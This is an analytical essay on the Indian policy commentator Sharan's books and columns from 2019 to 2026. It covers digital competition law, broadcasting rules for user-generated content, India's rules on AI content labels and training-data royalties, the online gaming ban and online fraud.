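The subject list also mentions farmers' field schools, an alternative to both apps and paper forms, where farmers learn to manage pests by inspecting crops together. A phone can deliver advice more cheaply, but it can't easily replace this hands-on practice.

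Bal and Sharan's *Is Data Is the New Oil?* (2022) runs to 32 pages, about a quarter of the book. The extra "is" in the title appears on the publisher's website. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, helped popularise the phrase "data is the new oil" in India when he used it at an industry conference in 2017. The subject list includes him and data sovereignty, the idea that a country should control the data its people generate.

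Governments usually claim ownership of the oil under their soil, or at least a large share of the proceeds. Comparing data to oil can therefore justify a similar claim on the data that companies hold. Bal and Sharan had already opposed such a claim in their 2019 reply to the draft e-commerce policy, where they denied that data was the "foundational catalyst" of digital innovation.

Data differs from oil in important ways. A barrel of oil has a market price, while a list of shoppers' addresses may be worth a lot to a courier and nothing to a hospital. This supports Bal and Sharan's view that the value lies in what people do with data. But oil can be burned only once, whereas any number of companies can use the same dataset. That helps the other side, because sharing can create value and leave the original owner with just as much data, though the owner may still lose a competitive advantage.

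The last chapter before the conclusion is Bal and Sharan's *Digital in the Time of COVID* (2022). India's vaccination campaign illustrated a problem that worried them, the exclusion of people without digital access. When adults under 45 became eligible in May 2021, they had to book online, which shut out many people without a smartphone or a reliable connection. Officials began allowing walk-in registration later that month. Online booking helped manage scarce doses, but making it the only option was a mistake.

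The book appeared in a series on modernity edited by the scholar Saurabh Dube, which may explain why Bal and Sharan framed a technology policy book around what it means to be modern. It does not seem to have attracted academic reviews, but it was discussed publicly in Delhi on 1 December 2022, alongside a book by Dube. According to IIC Delhi (2022), the discussants included Mahesh Uppal of the firm ComFirst India and three professors, among them Projit Mukharji, who works on the history and sociology of science.

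### From the first book to the second

The second book can seem like a change of heart, because in 2019 Sharan sometimes sounded very keen on new technology. That November, he and Megha Patnaik praised the telecom regulator for cutting the fee that phone companies pay to connect calls to each other's networks from 14 paise a minute to 6 (a paisa is a hundredth of a rupee). The cut made older networks less profitable to keep, and they credited it with speeding up the move to 4G and the boom in data use.

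But he had doubts in 2019 too. In February he and Trishi Jindal wrote that the internet, once expected to liberate society, now looked more like "a manifestation of many of the ills of society", such as hate speech. In March he and Bal told the government that it could not call Digital India, its flagship technology programme, an "unqualified success" while claiming that Indian companies were too far behind to compete without protection.

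The second book also shares a central point with Sharan's 2019 columns, that having a lot of data doesn't make a country rich. He used it in 2019 to criticise a state that wanted to redistribute companies' data, and in 2022 he and Bal extended it to a state that expects its services to improve because it has digitised them. On this reading, the second book mainly adds to his older complaints about government.

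The measure of success changed, however. In the January 2019 column, Sharan judged digital markets largely by how much value companies gained from them, and saw India's shortage of unicorns as the problem to solve. *The Dazzle of the Digital* evaluates technology by whether it leaves society better off, and a country with plenty of unicorns could still do badly by that measure.

According to Routledge, Bal and Sharan took the examples for their criticism from private markets as well as public services. This is awkward for Sharan's earlier position, because stronger intellectual property rights would do little about a private service that makes money but leaves its users worse off, whereas regulation might help.

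## Public comment on digital regulation and AI, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, Sharan has commented on policy mostly in newspaper columns, as a partner at Koan Advisory Group. ThePrint identified him as a partner there around New Year 2026. His inSIG profile also lists him as a board member of the Esya Centre, an adviser to SITARA (an accelerator for Indian science and technology ventures), and a co-founder and board member of Savikalpa Sciences (a healthcare research company). The profile mentions his 2022 book but is undated, so he may have since left any of those three posts. His fellowship at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) seems to have ended, because the foundation describes it in the past tense.

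Most of the columns are about digital regulation. They cover AI only briefly, and the column in which he criticises India's approach to AI regulation has three paragraphs on the subject.

He wrote several pieces for Businessworld, apparently during the pandemic in 2020. He wanted governments to let online shops keep selling non-essential goods, and he recommended contactless cards to revive demand. He also thought India should reform its markets for land, labour and capital to win export business from China.

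His point about online pharmacies was more original. He wanted the government to settle whether they were legal separately from how well they behaved, because legal uncertainty encourages new companies to grow until they are "too big to regulate". There is some evidence for this. The government published draft rules in 2018 and left them unfinished, the Delhi High Court ordered a halt to online sales that December, and the companies kept growing anyway. But the two questions are hard to separate for medicines, since an online pharmacy's legality would depend largely on whether it checks prescriptions properly.

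### Forecasts after the 2024 election

In June 2024 the Bharatiya Janata Party lost its majority in Parliament and had to govern with allies. In *India's 2024 General Election*, Sharan (2024) predicted what this would mean for technology companies. He complained that the last government had passed its data protection bill in 53 minutes and a telecoms bill while two-thirds of the opposition was absent, and he expected a coalition to consult more.

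| Subject | Sharan's forecast, June 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection rules | Little opposition, possible delay | The government issued them in November 2025, 27 months after the Act |
| Broadcasting bill | More resistance unless the ministry reformed it | The ministry withdrew a revised draft in August 2024 |
| Digital competition bill | Unlikely to pass without a clearer justification | The government withdrew it in 2025, then took up a revised version |
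| Social media rules | Further amendments | The government tightened them in February 2026 |
| Electric vehicle subsidies | Some uncertainty | The government began a new scheme in October 2024 |
| Online gaming | Many more voices, perhaps self-regulation or co-regulation | Parliament banned real-money games in August 2025 |

Sharan's predictions about which laws would stall held up well. His explanation, that coalition bargaining would slow them down, looks weaker because both houses of Parliament passed the gaming ban within two days of its introduction.

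### The digital competition bill

Sharan firmly opposed the Digital Competition Bill. It would let the Competition Commission of India designate very large companies as "Systemically Significant Digital Enterprises" and bar them from certain practices, including self-preferencing (ranking their own products above their rivals') and tying (making customers take one product to get another). *India's Digital Competition Bill* (2026), a paper from the technology industry lobby CCIA, traces the model to the European Union's Digital Markets Act and to similar British and Japanese laws.

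Sharan called the bill too broad and prescriptive, and thought only "narrow protectionist lobbies" supported it. His column offers no further evidence for the claim about its supporters, which is wrong. According to Mondaq's *Digital markets and the Indian competition regulatory landscape*, the bill came from a committee that the government set up after a report by Parliament's finance committee.

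The official committee's main argument was that the existing law works too slowly. The Commission acts after the event, and it has to define the market, show that the company dominates it and then show abuse. Its case over Google's Android contracts began in April 2019 and reached a decision in October 2022, and a smaller rival may not survive that long.

The better objection to the bill is that the same conduct can be harmful in one market and useful in another. In *Assessing the Nine Anticompetitive Practices Under the Draft Digital Competition Bill*, Bhandari (2025) reviewed the listed practices and concluded that many of them can also help competition. For instance, a phone maker that builds in a security tool is tying two products together, and most buyers are probably glad of it. This supports Sharan's complaint about prescriptive rules but doesn't solve the problem of delay. Sharan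 had called for stronger competition regulation in 2018 but did not suggest another way to solve that problem.

### User-generated content

Two weeks after the election column, Sharan returned to the broadcasting bill. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting had begun discussing whether the bill should cover user-generated content, meaning the videos and posts people upload to services such as YouTube. Sharan (2024), in *The unintended consequences of regulating User-Generated Content*, pointed out that the public draft already covered some of it. Anyone who "systematically" produced news and current affairs online could come under the same programme and advertising codes as a television channel. One of those codes forbids content that offends "good taste or decency", which goes well beyond the Constitution's limits on speech.

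Much of his argument was commercial. Indians had downloaded 26 billion apps the year before, but India ranked only about 25th in the world in revenue from the main app stores. He inferred that Indian users want free or cheap content, which uploaded videos supply at almost no cost. YouTube alone had nearly 500 million users in India. If creators had to follow television's codes, he expected them to produce the same shouting news anchors and formulaic soap operas as television.

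He also thought the rules would hurt Indians most. The ministry could not enforce them on creators abroad, and a global service with a huge catalogue could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small Indian one.

The figures show that user-generated content is popular, but they are less useful for judging the bill. By Sharan's count, India had about three million creators, of whom 150,000, or 5%, could earn money from their work. Many of the creators he had in mind, such as a young woman who made clothes and reached the Cannes film festival, did not produce news. They were at risk only if officials read "news and current affairs" very loosely. His worry about the vague definition was fair, and a narrower definition would have addressed much of it.

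The ministry wanted a single broadcasting law to replace a 1995 cable television act. A news presenter with ten million YouTube subscribers can influence an election as much as one on a cable channel, and it is hard to see why only the cable presenter should have to follow a code. Sharan could have replied that the television codes are bad for television too, and he came close to this in his remarks about soap operas. That reply would have made his argument about free speech stronger than his argument about app revenues.

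Sharan's view of the value of digitisation also changed. In January 2019 he treated India's low spending on digital services as a weakness. By 2024 he saw the "true benefits of digitisation" in anyone's ability to make a video and reach the whole country, even though most viewers paid nothing.

### AI rules

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI, has generally preferred light regulation, with exceptions. In March 2024 it told companies to get permission before releasing untested AI models, then dropped the demand within two weeks. The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, written by a government-appointed committee, recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now. But MeitY had proposed compulsory labels for AI-generated content in October, and in December a committee under the industry department proposed compulsory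 royalties for AI training. In February 2026, shortly before the government hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, MeitY made the labels law. Hairsine (2026) reported in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* that the ministry also cut the time platforms have to obey official takedown requests from 36 hours to three.

Sharan commented between the December proposal and the February rules, in a column for ThePrint titled *2025 and India's tech ambitions. What we got right and wrong*. He called India's approach to AI regulation "scattered and internally inconsistent" and wanted the country to take a more sober view of it in 2026. He thought it was more useful to ask how AI was changing markets, work and society than to worry about when an AI investment bubble might burst. The column then turns to regulation and does not discuss the changes to work.

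Rajagopalan (2026), in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, calling the country's AI regulation "surprisingly light-touch and sensible". Both views have some support, since India has no general AI law and its official guidelines advise against rushing into one, but individual departments keep proposing strict rules on particular subjects. Sharan discussed only the strict proposals and did not mention the guidelines, which were then less than two months old and were the government's main attempt at the coherence he was asking for.

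#### Labels on AI-generated content

His first example was the plan to watermark all AI-generated content on social media. He considered it impractical and thought it would weaken safe harbour, the legal protection that keeps a platform from being liable for what its users post, as long as it takes reasonable care and obeys takedown orders. If a platform can lose that protection by missing a label, it has to inspect everything in advance. For example, if a user uploads a fake video of a politician without declaring it AI-generated, a platform that fails to spot it might have to defend itself in court. This gives platforms a reason to remove anything that looks doubtful.

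YouTube has asked creators to disclose realistic AI-made scenes since 2024, so labels are workable for people who cooperate. But people who want to deceive will not disclose, and detection software still misses a lot, so labels are likely to work worst on the content that worries the government most.

MeitY's final rules relaxed the draft's labelling requirements but were stricter in other respects. In a ThePrint article, *India's AI rules risk curbing lawful content. Three-hour takedown policy is unprecedented*, some of Sharan's colleagues at Koan welcomed the removal of a requirement that labels cover at least 10% of the screen. They criticised the three-hour deadline, which was not in the draft and applies to all illegal content, AI-generated or not. They also warned that platforms with more than five million users could lose safe harbour if they failed to act on illegal content found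 through their own monitoring. This risk is close to the one Sharan had described.

The case for a short deadline is strong for some content. Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* (2026) defends the shorter deadline by arguing that most of the harm comes early, and that other people have copied and reposted the material by the time a platform responds after a day and a half. The rules allow only two hours for intimate images shared without consent. Few people would want the victim to wait longer, but the government applied nearly the same deadline to everything else, which the harm from intimate images doesn't justify.

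#### Payment for training data

Sharan's second example was *One nation one license one payment*, the December 2025 working paper on generative AI and copyright, which he called "deeply regressive". The committee proposed to let AI companies train their models on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, in return for a royalty. According to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI copyright licensing one nation one license one payment framework* (2025), copyright owners could not opt out, and a company would start paying only when it made money from its product. It would pay a fixed share of its worldwide gross revenue to a single non-profit body, which would distribute the money to creators. Mondaq's *TechTicker Issue 73* (2025) adds that a government-appointed committee would set the rate, which courts could review.

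Sharan objected mainly to the rate-setting, which he saw as a command-and-control approach to a field where markets adapt faster than officials can. He had opposed statutory licences for music streaming in 2019 on similar grounds. The column gives no figures, but an example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the committee sets the rate at 1%, and an AI company earns $2 billion a year worldwide.

- Royalty to India: 1% × $2 billion = $20 million
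- Royalty if Indian works are 1% of its training data: $20 million
- Royalty if they are 20% of it: still $20 million
- Total if twenty countries adopt the same rule: 20 × $20 million = $400 million, or 20% of revenue

Since the royalty is charged on revenue, not profit, even a company losing money would owe it. The parties to a private deal could take account of how useful the works were, which would be hard to do with an official rate.

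The committee had considered and rejected private deals. According to Mondaq's *India's first GenAI litigation and the case for a statutory licensing model*, its members thought voluntary licensing was unworkable at scale and feared that some owners would hold out for more. They also thought that letting companies train for free would weaken creators' incentives. The point about scale is a serious problem for Sharan. A streaming service can negotiate with a few hundred labels, but a training set may contain work by millions of people, most of whom AI companies will never contact. Large newspapers have signed licensing deals, but a Hindi poet with a blog would probably get nothing from a voluntary market and a little from the committee's fund.

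A market in licences also needs clear law on whether training requires permission, and Indian courts have not settled this. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024, and Chambers' *Delhi High Court's ANI v OpenAI* reports that the court declined to restrain ChatGPT while the case continues, partly because doing so might harm innovation. If the judges decide that training is lawful without permission, owners will have little to sell. Nasscom, the main lobby for India's software industry, dissented from the committee's proposal and asked for an exception that would let companies train for free. Sharan's "market-based mechanisms" could mean paid private licences or leaving AI companies alone. He didn't say which, and the two would have opposite effects on the writers and musicians whose property rights he usually defends.

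### Gaming, sovereignty and online fraud

In the same column, Sharan attacked the gaming ban, which he called "apocalyptic" for the industry. He accepted that addiction, fraud and money laundering were real concerns. But he argued that profits from real-money games had supported developers and creators who could then make other kinds of games, and that such a network is slow to rebuild after it collapses. *From Boom to Ban* likewise treats the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025, as a major shock to companies and jobs.

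The trouble with the cross-subsidy argument is that the money came from players' losses. The government estimated in 2025 that 450 million people were losing about ₹20,000 crore a year on these games. That averages only ₹444 each, but gambling losses usually fall heavily on a small number of people, who were in effect paying for the rest of the industry. It would be odd to keep an addictive product legal because it finances other games. A stronger argument against the ban is that players may move to illegal foreign sites with no safeguards. ORF's *Building A Regulatory Framework For Online Gaming In India* (2026) describes narrower tools used in other countries, such as identity checks, limits on minors' playing hours and strict rules on spending inside games.

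He feared similar damage to streaming if the government tightened content rules. He cited the Supreme Court proceedings over Ranveer Allahbadia, a podcaster whose crude joke on a comedy show caused an uproar in 2025. To show what was at stake, he wrote that streaming brings in more than half of all media advertising revenue. That figure looks like the share for all digital advertising, including search and social media, so streaming's own share is probably much smaller.

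Sharan thought India faced a choice on technological sovereignty, which extends data sovereignty to the computers that hold the data. India wants to process data for the rest of the world but also to tighten its control over data and cloud services at home. He saw Europe as a warning because the United States had just imposed visa bans on five Europeans linked to the regulation of American technology companies, and Europeans themselves were calling for looser data rules to help their AI firms.

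The visa bans show both the drawbacks of sovereignty and why governments want it. India had its own example in July 2025, when Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court. A company that can lose its email because of EU sanctions has a practical reason to want a domestic supplier, even an inferior one.

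Sharan wanted the state to do more about online fraud. In a "digital arrest" scam, a caller pretends to be the police, threatens the victim and makes them transfer money, often across borders. The bank sees a payment, the telecom company sees a spoofed call, the messaging service sees a breach of its policies, and the police arrive after the money has gone. Sharan thought more reporting requirements would not help much, and called for a new institution that could see all of this at once.

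Sharan's diagnosis is convincing, but his remedy is vague. India already has a national centre under the Home Ministry to coordinate work on cybercrime, and he did not explain what a new body would do differently. A body that could see people's calls, messages and payments together would also have a great deal of power over them, and he did not suggest any limits on that power.

This is also a change of emphasis from June 2024, when he welcomed a government of separate ministries, partly because technology companies could navigate between their "sometimes-competing agendas". By 2026 he was warning that fraudsters benefited from the gaps between ministries.
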